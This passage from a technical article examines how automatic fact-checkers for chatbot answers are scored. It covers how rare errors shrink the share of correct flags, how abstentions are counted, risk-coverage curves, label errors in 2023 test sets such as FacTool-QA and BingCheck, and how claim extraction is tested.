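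### Why most flags are wrong when errors are rare

The hit rate depends only on false claims and the false-alarm rate only on true ones, so neither changes just because a text contains fewer errors. The share of flags that are right does change, and drastically. In FacTool's test, 24% of the claims were false. Chatbots have improved since. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect. Here is what FacTool with GPT-4 would do with 1,000 claims at the old error rate and at 5%, if its hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same:

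| Claims that are false | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Flags that are right | True-class F1 | False-class F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 193 | 112 | 63% | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 40 | 140 | 22% | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

When 5% of claims are false, nearly four in five of FacTool's flags are false alarms. True-class F1 still rises, because there are more true claims to pass. For half of its flags to be right, FacTool would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 15% to about 4% without missing any more errors. This calculation is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the errors left in a better chatbot's answers are as easy to spot as ChatGPT's were in 2023.

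The choice between the two GPT-3.5 methods also depends on how common errors are. At a 5% error rate, FacTool would catch about 24 more errors per 1,000 claims than Self-Check without examples, but it would also raise about 161 more false alarms. FacTool would then be worth using only if missing an error were nearly seven times as bad as raising a false alarm.

Kim and colleagues faced this problem when checking references, where a false alarm accuses a named author of inventing one. In their main test set, 54% of the references are bad, but they consider about 2% realistic for conference submissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro catches 48% of the bad references and flags 5% of the good ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 catches 91% but flags 70% of the good ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the higher F1 on the test set, 0.73 against 0.63. At an error rate of 2%, however, about one in six of Gemini's flags would be right,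 compared with fewer than one in 35 of DeepSeek's, which is too few for a conference to use it.

Kim and colleagues point out that ranking programs by the share of correct flags gives the same order at any error rate, because the order depends only on the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 5.5 for FacTool with GPT-4 and 2.9 with GPT-3.5. When they reworded their prompt, a single model's false-alarm rate moved by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the order of the models hardly changed. A developer who uses a published false-alarm rate to predict how many warnings users will see could therefore be far off.

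### Scoring whole answers

Some comparisons score whole answers instead of claims. Chern and colleagues labelled an answer false if it contained at least one false claim. By the same derivation as before, FacTool with GPT-4 rejected 25 of the 27 false answers and passed 14 of the 23 answers without errors. Its true-class F1 is 0.72 for answers, down from 0.89 for claims, and its false-class F1 is 0.82, up from 0.71.

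The scores move in opposite directions because one flag is enough to reject an answer. Suppose each true claim has a 15% chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others. An answer with five true claims would then pass about 45% of the time, and one with ten would pass about 20% of the time. FacTool passed 61% of the error-free answers, so either those answers were shorter than average or its false alarms were clustered in the same answers.

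False alarms can even improve the score. If an answer has one false claim and four true ones, there is roughly a 9% chance that FacTool misses the false claim but flags at least one of the others. FacTool then rejects the answer, which counts as a success even though the user is pointed to the wrong sentence.

A response-level score therefore depends on how long the answers are, so scores from test sets with short and long answers aren't comparable. It also depends on how the checker reaches its verdict on an answer. In Chern and colleagues' test, GPT-4's Self-Check without examples flagged 57 claims but rejected only 6 answers. Since the answers averaged fewer than five claims, GPT-4 probably judged each answer as a whole instead of combining its verdicts on the claims. It caught only 5 of the 27 false answers, but its response-level F1 for the true class was 0.66, higher than the 0.53 of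 FacTool with GPT-3.5, which caught 22.

The number of failed answers also depends on how serious an error has to be to count. In OpenAI's chart, gpt-5-thinking gave about 7.2 correct claims per answer with a 4.5% error rate, which implies about 7.5 claims in total. If the errors fell at random, 29% of answers would contain at least one. OpenAI reports that only 4.8% of answers failed, because it fails an answer only for a major error, while its claim-level rate includes minor ones. Under Chern and colleagues' rule, gpt-5-thinking's failure rate on the same answers would be several times higher.

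### How much 56 false claims can show

FacTool with GPT-4 caught 45 of 56 false claims, a hit rate of 0.80 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.89 (Wilson's method). With GPT-3.5 it caught 43, a difference too small to be evidence that GPT-4 finds more errors. The interval for the false-alarm rate is 10% to 21%. If 5% of claims are false, 15% of FacTool's flags would be right at the pessimistic ends of both intervals, and 31% at the optimistic ends.

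Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 56 false claims as independent. Claims from one answer share a topic, and searches for them often return the same pages, so a checker that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the others, especially if the claims overlap. In the extreme case, where FacTool catches either all the errors in an answer or none, the 56 claims provide only about as much information as the 27 answers they came from. The interval for the hit rate would then be roughly 0.62 to 0.91.

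The remedy is to resample answers instead of claims. A researcher draws 50 answers at random from the 50 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score on all the claims in the drawn answers. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the 95% confidence interval. To compare two checkers, the researcher scores both on every draw and calculates the difference in their scores each time, so that a draw with unusually hard answers affects both. Resampling requires the verdict on every claim, which is a good reason to publish the verdicts.

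Kim and colleagues made such a paired comparison, on references, between their two best language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.3 percentage points of F1, with a p-value of 0.74, so a gap this small would be unremarkable if the models were equally good. Opus led in an earlier run, from May 2026. The models behind a company's service can change without notice, and a confidence interval from a single run doesn't account for such changes.

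### Three ways to score "not enough evidence"

A checker with a third verdict can decline to label a claim true or false. Verdict coverage is the share of extracted claims that it does label true or false. Claims that the extraction step left out are measured separately, by extraction coverage.

"Not enough evidence" can mean that the evidence doesn't settle a claim or that the checker isn't confident enough to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) separates the two. Its program splits a scientific claim into conditions and compares each with the evidence. It supports the claim if the evidence backs every critical condition, refutes it if the evidence contradicts one of them, and otherwise answers "not enough information", which can be right or wrong like the other two verdicts. The program withholds any of the three verdicts if its confidence is below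 a threshold. Yang's agent, described above, uses "uncertain" for both situations.

If the annotators could also choose "not enough evidence", a checker that gives this verdict is right whenever they did. Many test sets have only true and false as gold labels, however, and then researchers do one of three things:

- They count the missing verdict as a mistake.
- They leave the claim out, and score only the claims with a verdict.
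- They convert the missing verdict into one of the other two.

Counting abstentions as mistakes rewards guessing, because a guess might be right and an abstention can't be. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes this argument about chatbots and recommends counting right answers, errors and abstentions separately. Its example is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. In the results from OpenAI's system card, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, 24% to 22%, but it answered 75% incorrectly, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24% right.

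Leaving abstentions out of the score has the opposite fault, because a checker could judge only the ten easiest claims in a test and score 100%. The penalties that Abdaljalil and colleagues use in *Knowing When Not to Answer* have the same loophole. They are largest for wrongly supporting a claim, smaller for wrongly refuting one, and zero for abstaining, so a program that never answers gets the best possible score. Accuracy on answered claims is meaningful only alongside verdict coverage.

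The way abstentions are counted can change a checker's score substantially. Kim and colleagues tested bibtex-updater, a program they wrote themselves, which reaches a verdict on 86% of references (its coverage). It catches 82% of the bad references if abstentions count as "this reference is fine" and 99% if they are left out, with a false-alarm rate of about 5% either way. The 99% is an upper bound because Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test. They recommend publishing the coverage with every score that omits abstentions, along with a second score that counts each abstention as flagging a bad reference.

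Seo and colleagues convert in the other direction. Some of their datasets distinguish statements that a document contradicts from statements it merely doesn't support, and they label both "not attributable". Their scoring therefore doesn't penalize a verifier that can't tell a refuted claim from an unsettled one. This is fair for testing whether a document supports a statement, but the resulting F1 doesn't measure how well a verifier finds false claims.

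### Plotting accuracy against coverage

If a checker gives a confidence with each verdict, researchers don't have to accept its own decisions about when to abstain. They can sort the verdicts from most to least confident, keep only those above a threshold, and calculate the accuracy of what is left. Moving the threshold from high to low traces a curve of accuracy against coverage. Abdaljalil and colleagues and many others plot the error rate instead, which they call selective risk. For a threshold τ:

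```
coverage(τ) = verdicts with confidence ≥ τ  /  all claims
risk(τ)     = wrong verdicts with confidence ≥ τ  /  verdicts with confidence ≥ τ
accuracy(τ) = 1 − risk(τ)
```

Suppose a checker judges ten claims and, when its verdicts are ranked from most to least confident, the sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. Its accuracy is 100% at 50% coverage, 88% at 80% coverage and 70% at full coverage. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, accuracy would stay around 70% at every threshold, and abstaining would only reduce the number of answers.

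A common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. AURC averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would use, so the error rate at a fixed coverage and the coverage possible at a fixed error rate are often more informative. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports both for Qwen-7B, a small model, on multiple-choice questions. It compares two confidence signals, the average log-likelihood of the answer, which measures how expected its words are to the model, and the model's own verification of its answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the error at 80% coverage was 37% with log-likelihood and 27% with self-verification. With a 10% error limit, self-verification let the model answer 46% of the questions instead of 1%. A signal that works on one kind of claim may be of little use on another. On TruthfulQA,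 whose questions play on common misconceptions, self-verification lowered the error at 80% coverage only from 44% to 40%, and another log-likelihood signal did better.

Keeping slightly fewer claims can remove most of the unsupported ones. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares rules for choosing which critical claims in a medical answer to keep. On the development data, a simple threshold kept 98.7% of the critical claims, and 4.2% of those it kept lacked support. A fuller selection rule kept 96.2%, with 1.0% lacking support. The gold labels are weak labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

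Abstaining doesn't always reduce error, though. In Abdaljalil and colleagues' results for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the error rate with GPT-4o-mini was 51.5% over all questions and 56.0% after the program dropped the least confident fifth. The error rate rose for all six models they tried. The program's confidence was evidently a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong, at least until it abstained much more. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that withholding low-confidence answers sharply reduces error, often by half, but their PubMedQA table doesn't show this at the coverage levels it lists.

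Their other test, on the scientific claims of SciFact, has a different problem. When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the comparison with the evidence, the program always defaulted to "not enough information" and scored 100%. When they forced it to give a definite answer, it scored 0%. Both scores are possible only if the gold label for every claim in the test was "not enough information". Abdaljalil and colleagues warn that the 100% is meaningless, but the curve for the full program has the same weakness, since a test without any supported or refuted claims can't show whether a checker tells true claims from false ones.

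Agreement between repeated runs can also serve as a measure of confidence. *Global-Liar* has the model judge each statement five times and takes the most frequent verdict. Its "certainty rate" is the share of statements on which a clear majority of runs chose true or false. This is verdict coverage based on agreement instead of reported confidence. It works for models that don't report a confidence, but a model that has learned something wrong may give the same wrong verdict in all five runs.

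### Yang's test of a checker that may abstain

Yang applied these measures to the agent that chooses its own tools and may answer "uncertain". The test has 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false, from eight fields including medicine, history and common misconceptions. Yang compared the agent with three methods that had to choose between true and false: GPT-5.4 on its own, GPT-5.4 with instructions to reason step by step, and GPT-5.4 with repeated web searches. The agent also ran on GPT-5.4, so differences in the results aren't due to the underlying model. The counts are again derived from the published percentages.

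| Method | Right | Wrong | Uncertain | Accuracy, counting "uncertain" as wrong | Accuracy on answered claims | Verdict coverage | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 92 | 3 | 0 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 100% | 0.0048 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92 | 3 | 0 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 100% | 0.0096 |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | 0 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 100% | 0.0082 |
| Yang's agent | 87 | 2 | 6 | 91.6% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 0.0182 |

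The agent made two mistakes on the 89 claims it answered, and the web-search method made two on all 95. Yang describes the agent as giving up a little coverage to stay accurate on the claims it answers, but these counts don't show that abstaining improved its accuracy. Web search must have been right on at least four of the six claims the agent declined, and dropping six claims at random from the web-search results would, on average, leave their accuracy unchanged at 97.9%.

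The agent put five of the six claims it marked "uncertain" in its category for web pages, news and forums. Yang argues from this that the agent abstained where the evidence was weak, but it put most of the 95 claims in that category, so about five out of six would be expected anyway. Three of the six claims were true and three were false, so the agent was at least not using "uncertain" as another way to call a claim false.

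The agent also does worst on all three measures of its confidence, partly because of how they count abstentions. For AURC, Yang sorts all 95 outputs by confidence and counts "uncertain" as wrong, so an agent that is very sure the evidence is insufficient has an error near the top of its list. The same rule affects the expected calibration error, which groups outputs by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that is right. The agent's calibration error is 0.051, against 0.010 for web search. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a checker gives to "true" and the actual label, 1 or 0. Yang treats "uncertain" as a probability of one half, so each abstention has a squared gap of 0.25 whichever label is correct. The agent's six abstentions account for about 40% of its Brier score of 0.0385.

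Web search has the best calibration error and Brier score, but GPT-5.4 without tools has the lowest AURC, although Yang reports that web search is best on all three measures. Each method made only two or three mistakes, so a single confident error is enough to change the AURC order.

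## Choosing labelled claims: the test sets and their errors

Researchers have mostly compared claim-level fact-checkers on four sets of labelled claims from 2023. Three contain answers by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the fourth contains answers by Bing Chat, a chatbot connected to a search engine. The table leaves out claims the annotators could not settle.

| Test set | Answers | Source of the questions | Who labelled the claims | True | False | Share false |
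|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 50 | Quora, TruthfulQA and similar | FacTool's developers | 177 | 56 | 24% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 94 | Known ChatGPT failures, the researchers' own questions, Dolly-15k | Ten students and researchers, in pairs | 472 | 159 | 25% |
| FELM-WK | 184 | World-knowledge questions | Human annotators | 385 | 147 | 28% |
| BingCheck | 396 | ChatGPT playing a curious user | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 3,581 | 42 | 1% |

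For FacTool-QA, Chern and colleagues had ChatGPT extract the claims with the same prompt that FacTool uses, and then labelled the claims themselves. The test claims are therefore in the short form that suits FacTool. Some have no clear answer, such as the claim that people all over the world enjoy fortune cookies. Another gives Jupiter's density as 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre, but some sources give 1.326, so the verdict depends on how much rounding the annotator allows.

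FELM-WK is the world-knowledge part of *FELM*, for which Chen and colleagues (2023) had people label segments of answers, each roughly a sentence, as true or false. A segment can contain several claims, so one label may cover both true and false ones.

The BingCheck answers are much longer than the others, at about 390 tokens (words or pieces of words), and yield almost ten claims each. To label them, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to correct the output of Self-Checker, the fact-checker described in their paper *Self-Checker*. The program proposed the claims, the evidence and the verdicts, and the workers corrected each before the program took the next step. The workers chose the evidence sentences from those Self-Checker had found, so a sentence it missed could not be labelled as evidence. Given the labelled claims,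 Self-Checker found 97% of the evidence sentences in BingCheck but only 35% of those in FEVER, an older set of claims about facts in Wikipedia. The way the BingCheck evidence was chosen probably explains much of this gap.

Li and colleagues then asked three more workers to review each record, and the majority judged 96% of the verdicts correct for the evidence shown. The other 4% comes to about 150 claims, more than three times the number of false claims in the set. If only a few dozen of these should have been labelled false, or were wrongly labelled false, a checker's hit rate on BingCheck would be very unreliable.

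### How people labelled Factcheck-Bench

Factcheck-Bench has the most careful procedure of the four. Wang and colleagues paired up ten people who knew fact-checking, from master's students to professors, and gave each pair 22 answers. The pairs went through Factcheck-GPT's eight steps in three stages. They first corrected the list of claims that ChatGPT had extracted, then judged five retrieved passages for each claim and the claim itself, and finally revised the answer.

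At each stage, the partners worked alone, then compared results and discussed the differences until they agreed. A third person joined for the second stage, and the group discarded cases still in dispute.

Annotators took 15 to 30 minutes to annotate an answer of 50 to 150 words with a purpose-built tool that let them click through suggestions instead of typing. In a trial without the tool, a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half, and a 400-word answer more than four hours. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may influence the labels. To limit this, they told annotators to search for themselves when the five passages didn't settle a claim. The annotators had to do so for 76 of the 159 false claims (48%) but only 125 of the 472 true ones (26%).

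Even so, 30 claims stayed undecided, many about specialist subjects such as genes or private details such as a company's revenue. Dropping disputed cases gives cleaner labels, but it also removes claims that are hard for people, which a checker in everyday use can't skip. People disagree fairly often before they discuss a claim. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) reports 75% agreement on whether a sentence contains an error and 60% on the type of error, for a set of about 1,000 annotations on answers by ChatGPT and Llama 2.

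### Answers selected for looking wrong

Because labelling was slow, Wang and colleagues wanted answers that were likely to contain errors. They started with 45 known failures. People had reported 23 of these on social media, in articles or in papers, and the researchers had provoked the other 22 with their own questions and confirmed them by hand.

The rest came from Dolly-15k, a collection of about 15,000 prompts and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. ChatGPT answered 5,473 of its questions. Wang and colleagues dropped answers that were short or close in meaning to the human answer, which left 1,091. They then used an automatic version of FActScore to estimate each answer's factual precision, and kept only the 70 that scored below 0.2. These are a little over 1% of the answers they began with, so the error rate in Factcheck-Bench doesn't show how often ChatGPT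 was wrong in ordinary use, even in 2023.

Along with bad answers, the filter also collected good ones that a program has trouble confirming. After further removals, 55 Dolly answers remained in the set, and the annotators found errors in only 24 of them. They found nothing wrong with the other 31, which the automatic method had rejected almost entirely. The true claims in Factcheck-Bench are therefore harder than average for automatic checkers to confirm, especially for checkers that search and read evidence much as the filter did. False-alarm rates measured on this set are probably higher than they would be on everyday answers.

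Results in *OpenFactCheck* support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues ran FacTool on GPT-3.5, and it wrongly flagged 26% of the true claims in Factcheck-Bench, 38% in FELM-WK and 41% in FacTool-QA. They then collected new answers to the same questions from GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models and checked those with FacTool on GPT-3.5 too. It judged between 89% and 94% of the claims true, so it flagged at most 11% of all claims. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been far lower than on the labelled sets, even though the questions were the same. The new answers may have contained easier claims, or FacTool may judge claims more accurately when it has extracted them itself.

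### One name, several test sets

Papers that report results on "FELM-WK" do not always use the same data. *OpenFactCheck* uses the 532 segments, of which 28% are false. For *FIRE*, Xie and colleagues treated each of the 184 answers as one claim, to keep each statement in its context. This raises the share of false items to 46%, because one false segment can make a whole answer false. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses another selection from FELM, 81 segments on world knowledge and writing.

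A program that calls every claim true has a precision equal to the share of true claims, so its precision can show which version of a test set it was scored on. In the *FIRE* results for FELM-WK, this precision is 0.72, which fits the 532 segments, but it should be 0.54, the share for the 184 answers. The program's printed true-class F1 is 0.84, which makes FIRE with GPT-4o, at 0.77, seem worse than a program that checks nothing. The correct baseline is 0.70. On the false class, the correction removes FIRE's lead, because calling everything false gives an F1 of 0.63 instead of the printed 0.44, and FIRE with GPT-4o also scores 0.63. *Factcheck-Bench* has a similar mismatch. Its "always false" program has a precision of 0.19, although about a quarter of the claims are false by the published counts.

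Xie and colleagues changed BingCheck even more for the *FIRE* comparison. Besides dropping the "not supported" claims, they counted "partially supported" claims as true, and kept all 42 false claims but only 100 of the 3,581 true ones. They kept so few true claims because a set with 1% false claims must be enormous to measure how well a system finds errors. But this raised the share of false claims from about 1% to 30%, which also raised the share of warnings that are right. On the reduced set, FIRE with GPT-4o-mini catches 28 of the 42 false claims and flags nine or ten of the 100 true ones, so about three in four of its warnings are right. If it flagged the same proportion of all 3,581 true claims, it would raise well over 300 false alarms, and only about one warning in 13 would be right.

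Counting partially supported claims as true also hides some errors. One BingCheck claim says that two brothers from Pakistan released the Brain computer virus on 19 January 1986. The evidence confirms the brothers and the year but not the day. Under the conversion rule, the claim is labelled true even if the day is wrong, so a checker that rejects the claim because of a mistake in the date is marked wrong.

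Different datasets can also share a name. *OpenFactCheck* calls its combined collection of four labelled sets "FactBench", but *FactBench* (2024) is a separate benchmark with its own prompts and answers.

### Faulty claims among FIRE's mistakes

Xie and colleagues examined 135 claims on which FIRE's verdict differed from the gold label and sorted them by cause. The totals match the scores of FIRE's GPT-4o-mini version.

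| Cause of the disagreement | FELM-WK | FacTool-QA | BingCheck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty claim or wrong label | 33 | 8 | 3 | 44 |
| Missing or wrong knowledge | 15 | 21 | 14 | 50 |
| Faulty or overly strict reasoning | 11 | 8 | 7 | 26 |
| Debatable subject | 7 | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 45 | 24 | 135 |

About a third of the apparent mistakes (44 of 135) were problems with the data. Thirteen of these items were not claims; one was just the name Elvis Presley. Another 20 were unclear or subjective, such as the statement that there is no record of how many sons "he" had. Xie and colleagues considered the labels on the remaining 11 wrong. For example, the claim that choosing local, organic food in season can reduce emissions from transport was labelled "false". If the 15 items on debatable subjects are included, 59 of the 135 disagreements (44%) had no clear right answer or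 had the wrong label.

Half of FIRE's disagreements with the labels on FELM-WK came from faulty data, which makes it the least reliable of the three sets that Xie and colleagues examined. Without the 33 faulty items, FIRE's accuracy there would rise from 64% to 78%. That correction is too generous because Xie and colleagues reviewed only the cases where FIRE disagreed with the label. If a label was wrong and FIRE made the same mistake, the item still counted as a success. Xie and colleagues, who developed FIRE, also decided whether FIRE or the label was at fault. For a fair correction, someone without a stake in the result would have to review a random sample of the agreements too, without seeing FIRE's verdicts.

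### Cleaning the labels with language models

*Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether such faults change which model comes out best. Seo and colleagues assembled 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, each with a statement, a document, and a label for whether the document supports the statement. Reviewing one example took about four minutes, so they used language models to choose the ones that people would see:

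1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. Seo and colleagues kept the 40% of examples where at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini, with three different prompts, assessed whether the explanations were complete, coherent and faithful. Only examples that passed all three assessments went on, which left 344.
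3. Two of the paper's authors reviewed each of these. They saw a model's explanation and answered whether it was right and whether anything about the case was debatable.

The reviewers concluded that 117 of the 344 examples had the wrong label and that 159 were ambiguous. The original label was right and the model clearly wrong in only 68 cases. Agreement in the first round of reviews was just 52%, so Seo and colleagues went back over many of the disputed cases. They then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. They compared nine models before and after these changes. The bottom four kept their places, and the top five changed as follows:

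| Model | Macro-F1 before | Rank before | Macro-F1 after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.760 | 1 | 0.860 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.734 | 2 | 0.812 | 5 |
| o1 | 0.727 | 3 | 0.854 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoning version | 0.708 | 4 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 0.697 | 5 | 0.817 | 4 |

The ranking changed only because MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check statements against documents, fell three places, which moved three other models up one each. MiniCheck originally led o1 by only 0.7 points, too small a gap to mean much with 1,749 examples. After cleaning, it trailed o1 by 4.2 points, which is a more substantial difference.

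Some of that deficit may come from the cleaning method. A wrong label was corrected only if at least one of the four selecting models had disagreed with it. If MiniCheck alone gave the right verdict, no reviewer saw the example, and MiniCheck was still marked wrong. Models that reason like the selecting models therefore stand to gain most from the corrections. Seo and colleagues left the four selecting models out of the ranking to avoid this kind of bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them, and one of the Llama models is related to a third.

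The same selection explains a result that Seo and colleagues find unintuitive. On the ambiguous examples, scored with their original labels, o1 has a macro-F1 of 0.09, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 0.14, while MiniCheck has the highest score, 0.31. An example could enter this group only if a strong model had contradicted its label, so other strong models will tend to contradict the label too and score badly. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets follow different conventions for ambiguous cases, which may also contribute.

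Nobody reviewed the other 1,405 examples, though Seo and colleagues report, without giving a number, that preliminary tests found few problems among them. The errors most likely to remain are those that people and models both make, such as overlooking one wrong detail in a long statement that is otherwise well supported. The label counts suggest such a bias. The two labels were about equally common at first, but after cleaning the set had 897 supported statements and 693 unsupported ones. Cleaning had mostly removed or reversed "not supported" labels, as one would expect if the selecting models were inclined to accept statements. In that case, a wrong "supported" label would rarely have reached a reviewer. Reviewing 100 randomly chosen examples from the unreviewed group would help. If none were wrong, the group's error rate would be below about 3%, or roughly 40 examples, with 95% confidence.

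Seo and colleagues warn that the 16% share of faulty examples doesn't apply to the original datasets. Before the review, a language model had already discarded statements it considered unverifiable or ambiguous. In a separate trial, this filter removed 38 of 100 statements from Factcheck-Bench. The filter was deliberately strict, so 38% is not an estimate of how many were actually unusable.

The study also provides little evidence about web search, because every example comes with its document. In one example, the document supports the statement only for a reader who knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname of Manchester United. A checker with a search engine could resolve this ambiguity by looking up the nickname. But searching brings other problems that a fixed document avoids, such as contradictory sources.

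### What answers from 2023 can still test

Some of the errors in these sets are crude by current standards. For example, Factcheck-Bench's annotators deleted a sentence in which ChatGPT had called Donald Trump the second black president. Catching such an error doesn't show that a checker can find the rarer mistakes of a 2026 model, which are more likely to involve an obscure detail or a misread source.

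The claims are also easy for newer backbones to judge from memory. Xie and colleagues found that FIRE with GPT-4o did about as well on FELM-WK and BingCheck without search as with it. They conclude that these sets rely largely on common knowledge, and call for claims that need rarer and more complex knowledge. A test on which searching makes no difference can't show which of two checkers searches better. The questions, answers and labels have also been public since 2023 and could be in later backbones' training data, so a high score might partly reflect recall of the test.

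The test sets also differ in answer length, with averages of 42 words in FacTool-QA, 51 in FELM-WK and 73 in Factcheck-Bench. Answers this short rarely require the checker to resolve a reference to something several paragraphs earlier or notice that two distant statements contradict each other.

The old sets remain useful for narrower purposes. Factcheck-Bench has human labels for 3,305 claim-passage pairs, and whether a passage supports a claim doesn't depend on which chatbot wrote the claim. Developers can also use the sets to test whether a change to a checker has broken something that used to work, and to compare their results with older published ones if the versions match.

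### Newer and longer answers

*FactBench* contains answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Llama 3.1 models to prompts in several tiers of difficulty. It compares FActScore, SAFE and Factcheck-GPT, which split answers into units of different sizes, and uses human labels to make their results comparable. Its answers are more recent than those in the four older sets, but still date from 2024.

*VeriFact* (2025) covers twelve models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and supplies a list of reference facts for each question, so scores can also reflect what an answer leaves out. But the paper's own checker extracts and judges the facts. Its verdicts are useful for comparing chatbots, but using them as gold labels to test another checker would show only how far the two checkers agree.

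ExpertQA contains 900 claims labelled by specialists in 32 fields. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* used it to compare two ways of detecting errors without a web search. The first measures where a text lies in a model's numerical representation of meaning, and the second uses a model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another. The first method was clearly better on ExpertQA, the second was better on a set of GPT-3 biographies, and the two were about equal on FELM. The paper attributes the reversal to the labelling rules, under which the biography annotators marked any wrong detail as a major inaccuracy, however close it was to the truth. The choice of test set can therefore determine which method appears better, even when people have labelled the claims carefully.

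For research reports written by AI agents, the claims that Huang and colleagues collected match current use more closely than any of the 2023 sets do. But their specialists misjudged many of the hidden test claims, so even an expert's first verdict on such texts needs checking before it is used as the gold label.

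## Testing claim extraction: what is missed, added or stripped of context

A checker searches only for evidence on the claims it extracts, so it can judge all of them correctly and still miss errors in the answer. Tests that supply ready-made claims can't detect these missed errors.

Suppose a longer answer about the Forth Bridge contains ten checkable facts, two of them false. It names Thomas Bouch as a designer, and it mentions in passing that the bridge is made of wrought iron, when it is steel. The extraction step returns nine claims, omitting the one about the iron. The verifier then rejects the claim about Bouch and passes the other eight.

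| | Nine extracted claims | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| False facts caught | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Factual precision | 8 of 9 = 89% | 8 of 10 = 80% |

Extraction coverage, the share of the answer's checkable content that reaches the list, is 90% here. That sounds good, but only half of the false facts reached the list, and those are the ones the user needs the checker to find. The share of an answer's errors that a checker catches is a product of two rates:

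```
errors caught / errors in the answer
    = (errors extracted / errors in the answer)
      × (errors caught / errors extracted)
```

FacTool with GPT-4 caught 80% of the false claims in its own test set, FacTool-QA. If its extraction step missed one in ten of the false facts in the answers, it would catch 72% of them overall. FacTool-QA can't be used to measure how often extraction misses facts, because ChatGPT wrote the test set's list of claims and any fact it skipped isn't there.

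Extraction can also add something the answer doesn't say, so the checker may report an error the chatbot never made. Or it can separate a statement from the context that made it true.

### What word overlap cannot show

Chern and colleagues tested FacTool's extraction step separately. They took 100 summaries from RoSE, for which people had written 527 short claims, and had three language models extract claims from them. For each extracted claim, they found the most similar human-written claim and measured the similarity with ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning. On the single-word version of ROUGE, GPT-4 and ChatGPT both averaged an F1 of about 0.79, and Flan-T5, a smaller open model, averaged 0.73. They concluded that the extracted claims closely match the human ones.

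The test barely measures omissions, because the average covers only the claims that a model extracted. A human-written claim with no counterpart doesn't lower the average, so a model that returned one perfect claim per summary and ignored the rest would score 1.0. The results include a "recall", but the published formula defines this as the share of words recovered within a matched pair, not the share of human claims that the model found.

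Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether two claims mean the same thing. If the human claim is "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" and the extracted claim has 1980 instead, five of the six words match and the F1 is 0.83, above ChatGPT's average. The accurate paraphrase "Traffic first crossed the Forth Bridge in 1890" scores only 0.71. BERTScore is more tolerant of paraphrase, but Chern and colleagues averaged it in the same way, so it can't reveal missing claims either. Claims may also have been easier to extract from the summaries than from chatbot answers, and FacTool's prompt contained two worked examples from RoSE.

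A program and a person can reasonably extract different numbers of claims from the same text, so comparing the counts isn't enough to test extraction. Wang and colleagues discuss a sentence in which ChatGPT says that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and therefore has no king. It can be treated as one false claim, or as two claims, of which the one about the monarchy is true. Splitting the sentence omits no facts, but it drops the word "therefore", and with it ChatGPT's mistaken idea that a constitutional monarchy can't have a king. Wang and colleagues allowed only one property or fact per claim, which gave 678 claims for the 311 sentences in Factcheck-Bench, about 2.2 per sentence.

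### Three separate tests

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes a fuller set of tests, developed at Microsoft. The tests check whether the answer implies each claim (entailment), whether the claims include everything checkable and nothing else (coverage), and whether a claim has lost context that would change its verdict (decontextualisation).

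Coverage can be measured at two levels. The sentence-level test checks only whether a method extracted at least one claim from a sentence that contains something checkable. For example, a method passes on "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" if it returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", although it has included an opinion and lost both numbers. The element-level test divides the sentence into pieces of information, marks each as checkable or not, and looks for it in the claims. The method then loses points for each missing number and for including "iconic".

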